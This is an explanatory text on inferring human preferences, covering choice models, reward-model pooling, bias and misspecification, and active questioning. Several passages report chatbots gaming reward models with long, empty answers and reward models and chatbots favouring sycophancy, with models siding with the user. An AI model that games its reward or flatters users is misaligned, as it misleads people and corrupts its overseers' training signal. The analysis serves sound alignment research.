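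Giving too much weight to recent evidence can reverse a travel agent's conclusion. Suppose a client books six cheap flights and then four fast ones. With $\beta$ at 1 and every booking counted equally, the probability that she values money is 0.88. An agent who considered only the last four bookings would put it at 0.02. Recent bookings deserve more weight if her tastes have changed, perhaps because of a new job, but the letter task had no such changes.

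Reasoning solved the problem, but only by doing the calculation that guessing had avoided. The models wrote more text as the number of letters grew, and they had to write it again for every new sequence. People who count often enough learn to do it quickly, but practice within a conversation didn't remove the models' need to write out their reasoning. Over ten games with feedback, their direct answers got worse and relied even more on recent letters, while the models grew more confident.

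*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) found a related weakness in seven models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models had to identify which of four types of viewer had given a series of movie ratings, then predict how that viewer would rate another movie. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. When the models were given the results of a series of coin tosses, the smaller ones changed their estimates too little, and the larger ones often became too sure that the coin was biased. A larger model may therefore avoid reacting too little to evidence about a client, but become overconfident instead.

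### One score for many raters

Developers also use amortized inference to train language models. They show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. A *reward model*, usually itself a language model, learns from many such comparisons to score any answer. The developers then train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The reward model can score millions of answers without anyone asking another person, let alone working out what that person values.

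The usual choice model is Boltzmann rationality with $\beta$ fixed at 1. The method fits only one $r$, although the comparisons come from many people who want different things, so it treats them all as one person who sometimes makes mistakes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out the effects of this pooling.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A by 1 unit and 40% prefer answer B by 10 units. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons. The reward model then learns

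$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

and favours A. But on average, B is worth more by $0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 1 = 3.4$ units. More comparisons would confirm the 60% without revealing the 3.4.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which saves the majority a few lines of text but means poorer students may never hear of money they need. This is also not the kind of agreement contractualists have in mind, since the minority never gets to bargain.

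With more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. If raters compare all pairs of $n$ answers equally often, an answer's position depends on the average share of comparisons it wins:

$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on a third. Suppose the developers add answer C. The 60% rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons against each of the others, for a score of 0.6. B wins only 40% of its comparisons against A but all of its comparisons against C, which everyone ranks below B, so B scores 0.7 and moves ahead of A.

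Raters who understand this have a reason to lie. If the 60% claim to rank C above B, B's score drops to 0.4, and A wins again.

Pooling is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks answers by their average value if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every answer and meet some mild conditions. Small differences in taste about wording could roughly fit that pattern. The Pell Grant doesn't, because it matters a great deal to some students and hardly at all to the rest. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons like these, so a better reward model would not solve the problem in every case.

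### When mistakes reveal how much people care

The Borda result assumes that raters always pick the answer they prefer. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang assume that raters sometimes make mistakes, as Boltzmann rationality predicts. People make more mistakes when they care less, so the mistakes carry information about how much they care.

In the 60/40 example, suppose every rater has a $\beta$ of 1. The 60%, who mildly prefer A, pick it 73% of the time. The 40%, who strongly prefer B, almost never pick A. A therefore wins only 44% of comparisons, and the reward model now scores B higher, which matches B's higher average value. A wins most comparisons only if $\beta$ is above about 1.6. A company that pays its raters to be more careful could therefore end up with a reward model that serves those raters worse on average.

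This help from mistakes has limits. Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by *distortion*, the best achievable average value divided by the average value that a method achieves. They put every person's values on a scale from 0 to 1. If each rater makes one comparison, then for any method there is some population in which the distortion is at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

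With $\beta$ at 5, this is about 2.5, so people can end up with only 40% of the average value they could have had. The standard method can do about twice as badly when $\beta$ is large. It can do far worse when developers also require the chatbot to stay close to its original behaviour, as they normally do. A rival method, which looks for answers that hold up in head-to-head votes against any alternative, comes close to the unavoidable minimum. These are worst cases, and a population whose members mostly agree would lose much less.

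Another response is to keep track of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to give each answer a range of scores instead of one. They used a public collection of comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The rate was 13% for a model that learned a range and judged answers by the low end, which made it avoid answers that some raters would strongly object to. Its accuracy on ordinary questions was only slightly lower. The same caution could count against an answer that mentions the Pell Grant if the majority disliked reading about it.

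### Length and agreement as stand-ins for quality

Even a single rater's choice is hard to interpret, because two answers can differ in thousands of ways. *From Weights to Words* (2026) identifies this as a basic problem with learning preferences from comparisons. If the better answer is also the longer one in 80% of the training pairs, a reward model can be right 80% of the time by measuring length. Measuring length takes much less computation than checking the content, and training doesn't penalise this shortcut until the paired answers are nearly always the same length or the longer one is often worse.

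Reward models pick up such cues. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five of them, including length, and notes that long answers often score highly regardless of how helpful they are. The RM-Bench benchmark tests for this by varying style and content separately. On its easy items, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and on its hard items the wrong answer does. According to *SteerRM* (2026), many reward models do about as well as random guessing on the hard items.

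*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports the results of an attempt to remove such biases from one reward model. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on RM-Bench. The last column is a simple average of the three scores.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 66.5 |
| Treated for several biases | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 65.7 |
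| Treated for length only | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 61.7 |

The untreated model did worse than chance when style favored the worse answer. Treating it for length alone overcorrected, and it failed on the easy items instead. The broader treatment balanced the scores better, but none of the treatments made the model more accurate on average; they changed which cases it got wrong. That can still be worthwhile, because a chatbot in training keeps trying answers until it finds ones that score highly. If long, empty answers score well, it will produce many of them, even if they were rare in the original comparisons.

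A length penalty can also remove information people want. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that longer answers sometimes score higher because they contain more useful information. It also warns that correcting one bias can push a chatbot towards others, such as sounding confident or agreeing with the user.

Agreement with the user, or *sycophancy*, is hard to remove because it can enter through the judgments a reward model is trained on. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that scores answers on a list of named criteria and learns how much weight to give each. The researchers fitted the weights to judgments that a Gemma model made while following Claude's constitution, a document of principles written by the AI company Anthropic. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but sycophancy still received a positive weight. Because it was a named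 criterion, the researchers could see the problem and penalise it, whereas in an ordinary reward model the same preference would be spread invisibly over millions of settings. Chatbots trained with the penalty were less swayed when a user said they liked or disliked a text.

Conversation itself can have a similar effect. Samanta and colleagues had models judge who was in the wrong in personal conflicts described on Reddit, a task closer to moral judgment than most of these tests. Models that talked with the person telling the story sided with that person more than models that only read the same account.

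*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), however, provides some evidence that reward models can judge content. It tested whether they could recognise answers that fit a particular user's wishes. The models' preferences held when the researchers paraphrased the answers, so the models must have responded to meaning. But the researchers had deliberately made good and bad answers look alike on the surface, so reward models may still follow style when answers differ in it.

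### Reasoning before scoring

Some newer reward models reason about the answers they are comparing before they score them. The model in *RM-R1* (2025) first writes criteria for the conversation, or solves the problem itself if the question is about mathematics or code, and then judges the answers against those criteria or that solution. It beat much larger models by up to 4.9% on average over three benchmarks. The models in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) can use more computation on harder comparisons, and their accuracy rises when they do.

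The extra computation helps most when an answer can be checked. For example, a reward model that works through each proof can rely less on length when comparing a long, confident proof that is wrong with a short one that is right. This narrows the amortization gap but requires a new calculation for every answer the model scores. When a chatbot produces millions of answers during training, these calculations cancel much of the saving in computation that made reward models attractive.

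Reasoning can't supply information that the comparisons left out. In the 60/40 example, a reward model that reasons for longer may estimate the 60% more exactly, but it still can't infer from the comparisons that the others care ten times as much. If raters rewarded flattery, training a model to agree with them encourages it to write criteria that flattery meets. Its criteria can also omit something a person cares about, just as a robot's list of features can.

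*From Weights to Words* suggests a way to make such omissions easier to notice. Language models prompted to explain a choice reliably produced sensible reasons, which researchers used to label the directions in which people's preferences vary. This improved predictions of preferences in experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing movies. A person can read the labels and object to one that is wrong, but someone still has to ask a person whom the omission affects. A reward model could generate long reasoning about the college chatbot and excellent criteria, and correctly predict that most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, while still missing the students who need that information.

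## Testing whether a shortcut has misread someone

More comparisons from the same users wouldn't reveal the college chatbot's mistake about the Pell Grant, because they would all support the same conclusion. To check a conclusion, an observer therefore has to separate random error, which shrinks with more choices or samples, from systematic misreading, which comes from a wrong assumption about the person.

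Random error is easy to measure. If someone picks the healthier lunch 90% of the time, an observer who has seen 100 lunches will typically misjudge that percentage by 3 points, and one who has seen 10,000 will misjudge it by 0.3. The observer can also estimate this error by splitting the lunches in half and comparing the results. But an observer who wrongly assumes the same $\beta$ for lunches and pensions makes the same mistake in both halves, so with more data the two results converge on the same wrong answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) also distinguishes random error from the error caused by a wrong assumption. If people don't choose as the model assumes, the calculation still yields a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the one they actually have.

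### Small mistakes with small effects

Every choice model is somewhat wrong, so it matters how far a small mistake spreads. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that under certain conditions the expected squared error in the inferred values is at most proportional to the error in the choice model:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[D(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi)\big]$$

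Here $\theta$ is what the person values and $\hat\theta$ is what the observer infers. The person's real choice probabilities are $\pi$, and the observer's model would predict $\hat\pi$ for someone with those values. $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. The constant $c$ reflects how strongly choices respond to values.

Suppose the cheap flight is worth one unit more to a client than the fast one, and $\beta$ is 1. The website lists the cheap flight first, which adds 0.1 to its appeal, and the travel agent doesn't know this. The client books the cheap flight 75.0% of the time, while the agent's model predicts 73.1% for a difference of 1. After many bookings, the agent infers a difference of 1.1 instead. If the agent knows that the true difference lies between −2 and 2, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.14. For a range of −5 to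 5, the guarantee weakens to 0.56, because $c$ is small when preferences are so strong that people almost always make the same choice.

The proof requires that once caring more about something has made an action less attractive, caring even more never makes it attractive again. Real choices can break this rule. Someone who cares little about fitness takes the lift, someone who cares more takes the stairs, and a runner who cares most takes the lift to save their legs for a race. A slight change in the choice model can then switch the best explanation of a lift ride from caring very little about fitness to caring a great deal, or the reverse.

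Hong and colleagues also constructed a case where a nearly correct model of a person leads to a badly wrong inference about their values. In an analogous case, a client hates expensive flights but has an irrational fondness for one exact high fare, and the agent sees only that booking. The agent would infer that the client likes expensive flights, even though its model of how the client chooses is right about every other fare. They consider this unlikely in practice because the bias has to affect the exact choice the agent observes.

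Their experiments support the optimistic result. Ten people steered a simulated spacecraft towards a landing pad, and the observer had to infer where the pad was. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they moved far enough sideways. The observer's estimates steadily improved as the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into its choice model. But the observer had to infer only one number, the pad's location, which is much easier than inferring someone's values.

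Larger mistakes in the choice model can seriously distort the inferred values. In the simulations of *Human irrationality*, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality damaged the inferences far more than the biases did. For example, a short-sighted walker heads for a nearby reward because a better one is too far away for them to consider. An observer who assumes the walker considered both concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

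### When the best option is still the favourite

A choice model can also be quite wrong about probabilities and still identify what someone likes best. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers the right best actions if, in every situation $s$, the person's most frequent choice is also their best one:

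$$\arg\max_a \pi(a \mid s) = \arg\max_a Q_R(s,a)$$

The person choosing lunches and pensions meets this condition, since they usually pick the better option in both cases. The observer correctly learns which lunch and which pension they prefer, and misjudges only how strong the two preferences are relative to each other. If a confusing form led the person to pick the worse pension 60% of the time, the observer would also be wrong about which pension they prefer.

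A wrong $\beta$ that applies equally to all choices is the only mistake that still lets the observer rank every possible course of action correctly, and not just find the best one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this mistake only rescales the values, so an observer who assumes a $\beta$ of 1 when it is really 2 infers values that are twice as large as the true ones but in the right order. Skalse and Abate found that the assumption that people always choose perfectly tolerates no mistakes.

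### Tiny mistakes with large effects

Some mistakes are dangerous however small they are. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examined what happens when the observer is slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future. A person with discount factor $\gamma$ values a reward one step later $\gamma$ times as much as the same reward now.

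Suppose a traveller can fly direct or stop overnight and take a second flight the next day. The traveller's $\gamma$ is 0.91, but the observer assumes 0.90. Under that assumption, the traveller's bookings imply that the direct flight is worth one unit more than the route with the stopover. Many reward functions fit this, including the following two:

| Inferred values | Direct flight | First leg | Second leg | Stopover route at 0.90 | Stopover route at 0.91 |
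|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 9.1 |
| Extreme | 10 | −900 | 1,010 | 9 | 19.1 |

Both explain the bookings equally well. But if an assistant adopts the extreme values and plans with the traveller's real $\gamma$, it will book the stopover that the traveller has been avoiding. In general, if the observer's assumed discount is $\hat\gamma$, taking $\hat\gamma x$ from the first leg and adding $x$ to the second changes nothing under that assumption. With the true discount, it changes the value of the route by

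$$(\gamma - \hat\gamma)\,x$$

Here that is $0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 10$. Since $x$ can be arbitrarily large, any error in $\gamma$, however small, can be unsafe.

The same thing happens with small mistakes about the effects of actions. On slippery ground, a step to the right might land the walker on the square directly to the right or on either diagonal, with equal probability. One reward function might assign 1 to each of these three squares, while another assigns −1 to the square directly to the right and 2 to each diagonal. A step to the right is worth 1 on average under both, so they predict the same behaviour. On dry ground, where the walker always lands directly to the right, the first reward function favours going right and the second favours going left.

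This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, who found that small errors about discounting do little harm. But they assume that only one reward function fits the evidence best, while Skalse and Abate consider the worst reward function that fits. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between numbers. Values of 0.01 and −0.01 for trains are very close, but one means liking trains and the other means disliking them.

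Few observers would believe that a traveller values the first leg at -900 units and the second at 1,010. A prior against such extremes removes most of the risk of misreading the traveller, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidates can help, provided the true values remain among them. Their theorem limits what an observer can guarantee but doesn't measure how often observers go wrong. An observer choosing among a handful of plausible candidates is much less likely to err than a neural network that can fit almost any reward function.

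### Predicting choices held back

The travel agent can set aside some of the client's bookings, infer her values from the rest, and predict the ones set aside. The agent should check its probabilities rather than just count correct predictions, because even a perfect model can't always predict what the client will choose when her preference is mild. If the agent gives the cheap flight a probability of 0.73 in each of 100 bookings it set aside, the client should have taken that flight about 73 times.

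Comparing predictions with later choices can reveal that the agent assumed the wrong set of options. The client saw only Northern and one rival, but the agent thought she had five airlines to choose from and concluded that she preferred Northern. The agent would therefore expect her to book about five of her next 20 trips with the other three airlines, but she will book none with them. The test also catches stereotypes that don't fit the client, and sometimes a value missing from the agent's list. A robot that estimates its confidence in each listed feature gets a similar warning, and an observer that switches assumptions when surprised runs a version of this test all the time.

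The test can't catch a misreading that predicts the same behaviour as the truth. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no method can distinguish two reward functions from behaviour alone if both lead to the same behaviour. The observer who undervalued the pension would pass easily. The test is harder to pass if the agent holds back a whole type of booking, such as every trip the client paid for herself, instead of a random sample.

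### Rerunning with a larger budget

An observer short of time can repeat a few inferences with, say, five times as many samples, candidates or steps of search. If the conclusion changes, the original inference used too few. This test exposes conclusions that relied on a single sample, too short a list of candidates, or a correction that stopped too early.

Repeating the estimate from a different starting point also helps reveal a misreading. The two travel agents each started from what they would pay for a direct flight, and one guessed too high for the client while the other guessed too low. The gap between their guesses shows that the starting point still influences each guess.

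More computation can't correct a wrong choice model or a wrong belief about what the client knew. It can make the answer worse if the observer also assumes the person thought for longer, since a perfect planner would never have wasted the key in the gem game. The observer should therefore consider more hypotheses about the person while keeping the person's assumed foresight fixed, then vary it separately.

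### Reordering the evidence or adding noise

If a client's tastes are stable and her bookings don't influence each other, the order of the bookings shouldn't change what an agent infers about her. For the client who made six cheap bookings and then four fast ones, an agent who considers only the last four is almost certain that she values time. When the list is reversed, the same agent is 98% sure that she values money.

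Shuffling the bookings exposes observers that copy the latest choice, drop a candidate too early or give recent evidence too much weight, as some language models do. It does not detect mistakes that affect every booking equally. It can also flag an observer that has made no mistake, since order matters if the client's tastes changed or she began collecting an airline's loyalty points.

Adding noise means changing details that should make no difference. An agent can leave out one booking at a time to see whether its conclusion depends on that booking, and a developer can write a longer version of an answer to see whether a reward model's score rises. The observer can also make small changes to its own assumptions. Moving $\gamma$ from 0.90 to 0.91 barely affects the modest reward function for the traveller but more than doubles the value that the extreme one gives the stopover route. A conclusion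 that passes these tests may still be wrong if the true assumption lies outside the range the observer tried.

### Changing the options or the person's information

An agent that sees a client book more flights to Vienna still can't tell whether she dislikes trains or has never heard of the night train. If the agent tells her about the train and she books it, ignorance becomes the better explanation for her earlier flights.

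*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that an inferred reward function can reflect beliefs, constraints and anything else the observer left out. New circumstances can separate these from what the person wants. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier work showing that evidence from several environments narrows the possible reward functions. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough in where actions lead, the inferred values will also work in new environments, even if the observer can't fully determine them.

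Observing the person in changed circumstances is the best test for projection, ignored circumstances and wrong assumptions about options. It also works for habits and roles. The agent can see what a client does when her usual flight is no longer available, or how a flight attendant treats passengers when off duty. The test can't reveal a bias that affects the person in every situation. It also can't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation, in which someone wants the opposite of what she seems to want and always picks the option she likes least, because that explanation fits her behavior in any circumstances. The change can also influence the person. A client may take the night train only because she took the agent's message as a recommendation.

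### Comparing easy and hard decisions

An observer who uses a single $\beta$ for every choice can mistake a person's difficulty in choosing for indifference to the outcome. To detect this mistake, the observer needs an easy choice and a hard one with something of equal value at stake in each.

Suppose saving an hour is always worth one unit to a client. When two fares appear side by side, her $\beta$ is 2 and she picks the better flight 88% of the time. When she has to add up baggage and seat fees, her $\beta$ is 0.5 and she picks the better flight 62% of the time. An agent who assumes a $\beta$ of 1 will infer that the hour is worth 2 units in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Because the estimates differ by a factor of four when only the presentation of the prices has changed, the agent should suspect the choice model.

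The comparison fails if the hour is really worth more on one trip than on the other, perhaps because one trip is a holiday and the other ends in a meeting. It also misses any mistake that distorts both choices equally, such as a wrong belief about how long the flights take.

| Shortcut | Typical misreading | Most useful test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few samples or an early stop | The conclusion depends on luck or the starting point | Larger budget, different starting point | Think longer when more is at stake |
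| Short list of values | A listed value gets the credit for a missing one | Choices where the two conflict | Ask what is missing |
| Copying or relying on habit | An old reason seems to apply still | Change the options | Find out why the person first chose |
| Projection | Ignorance looks like dislike | Give the person the information | Model what the person knows |
| Ignoring circumstances | The only available option looks like a favourite | Change the options or pressures | Record what was available |
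| One $\beta$ for every choice | Difficulty looks like indifference | Compare easy and hard decisions | Measure $\beta$ for each kind of choice |
| Simulating short plans | A distant goal looks like a nearby one | Vary the assumed foresight | Infer how far ahead the person looks |
| A trained model's guess | Recent or superficial cues dominate | Reorder the evidence, change the style | Check a sample of cases by full calculation |

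### What a question is worth

Often the quickest test is to ask. A question is worth asking if the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the trouble of asking it:

$$\text{value} = \sum_q P(q)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid q] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)] \;-\; \text{cost}$$

The sum runs over the possible answers $q$, and $U(a)$ is the payoff of action $a$. The formula is the same as the one for the value of computation, except that an answer replaces a step of thinking.

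After one cheap booking, the travel agent put the probability that the client values money at 0.73. If the right seat is worth 1 and the wrong seat 0, a perfectly reliable answer from the client raises the expected payoff from 0.73 to 1, a gain of 0.27, not counting the drawbacks of asking. An answer that is right 90% of the time adds 0.17. An answer that is right only 70% of the time adds nothing, because even if the client says she values time, the probability that she values money is still 0.54, and the agent will hold the same seat.

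In *active preference learning*, a system chooses which question to ask next, usually by showing the person two options and asking which they prefer. A common method picks the pair whose answer should reduce uncertainty about the person's values the most:

$$I = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_q\big[H(\theta \mid q)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty, and $\theta$ stands for the person's values. The table shows how much an agent would learn from three pairs of flights if "values money" and "values time" were equally likely and $\beta$ were 1. An agent that learned one bit would know for certain which of the two was true.

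| Pair of flights | Probability that the client picks the flight that suits her | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly cheaper or slightly faster | 0.73 | 0.16 bits |
| Much cheaper or much faster | 0.95 | 0.72 bits |
| One both cheaper and faster | High under either hypothesis | 0 bits |

The best pairs of options to ask about are those where the agent can't predict the answer, but each candidate value implies a clear one. Even an informative question may not improve the agent's decision. For example, a question about legroom could be very informative but wouldn't help the agent choose a seat if all the available seats have the same legroom.

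The same approach can reduce the number of comparisons that developers need from people who rate chatbot answers. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) presents a method for choosing which pairs to compare, with a problem-specific guarantee on how many labels it needs. But well-chosen questions can't make up for a reward model too simple to represent what people want. In the simulations of *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a reward model that could only add up weighted features stayed at a preference error above 10%, while a more flexible one kept improving. The system also had to ask more questions in these simulations when the answers were noisier.

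### Asking about what the person neglected

Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pay little attention to a nearby laptop. The cup then passes the laptop at varying distances, and the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to show that they do. *Robots That Know What to Ask* uses this variation to choose the robot's questions. Features that the person controls carefully vary little between demonstrations, so the robot asks about relevant features that vary a lot.

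Twelve people tested this by giving a real robot arm further demonstrations. The researchers scored the robot's preferred movements on a scale where the gap between the worst and best movements in a test set is 1. When the robot first named the feature it was unsure about, the extra demonstrations raised its score by 0.021. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned so far, so more evidence of the same kind made it slightly worse. The effects are small, and the researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature.

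The follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, has the person compare two movements instead of demonstrating again. The robot keeps what it has learned about well-demonstrated features, discards its beliefs about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant objects matter little. Most of its uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the usual method for choosing questions focuses on them.

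In simulations, this improved the robot's score by 13.0% over standard active learning after five questions and by 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 set-ups. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, the new starting beliefs and a message naming the feature to focus on each helped significantly, and helped more together. Participants rated the physical effort at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 in the earlier group, who had guided the arm by hand. In this study too, the researchers told the robot which features people had neglected. In the simulations, where the robot had to infer this itself, it sometimes discarded good information about a feature the person had demonstrated well.

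### When answers mislead

An answer is also a choice, so the observer needs a choice model to interpret it. People may misunderstand the question, say what sounds good, or consider only part of what matters to them. Even asking someone to focus on one feature changes what their answer means.

Suppose movement A keeps the cup farther from a person than movement B but tilts it more. The extra distance is worth 1 unit to the user, and the extra tilt loses 2. A user who considers everything picks A with probability 0.27. One who follows the instruction to think only about distance picks it with probability 0.73. If the robot takes the distance-only answer as an overall judgment, it will underestimate how much the user minds spilled coffee.

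*Asking Smarter Questions* deals with this by giving each feature its own $\beta$:

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{e^{\sum_i \beta_i \theta_i \phi_i(\text{A})}}{e^{\sum_i \beta_i \theta_i \phi_i(\text{A})} + e^{\sum_i \beta_i \theta_i \phi_i(\text{B})}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ measures feature $i$, such as tilt, and $\theta_i$ is how much the user cares about it. When the robot asks the user to focus on distance, it sets $\beta_i$ to zero for all other features, so it learns about distance and draws no conclusion about tilt.

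But the robot then learns nothing about how the user would trade one feature against another. In simulations with one neglected feature, focused questions helped at first, but the robot's score declined as it asked more of them, because distance came to outweigh everything else. Some participants noticed the same problem. One was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features themselves. The researchers suggest starting with focused questions and broadening them as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this with people.

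What people say can also conflict with what they do, as it often did among the real users in Qiu and colleagues' flight study. A client may say that emissions matter to her and keep booking the most polluting flight. She may have exaggerated, or the website may never have shown her the figures. The agent can show the emissions next to each fare and see whether she books differently next time.
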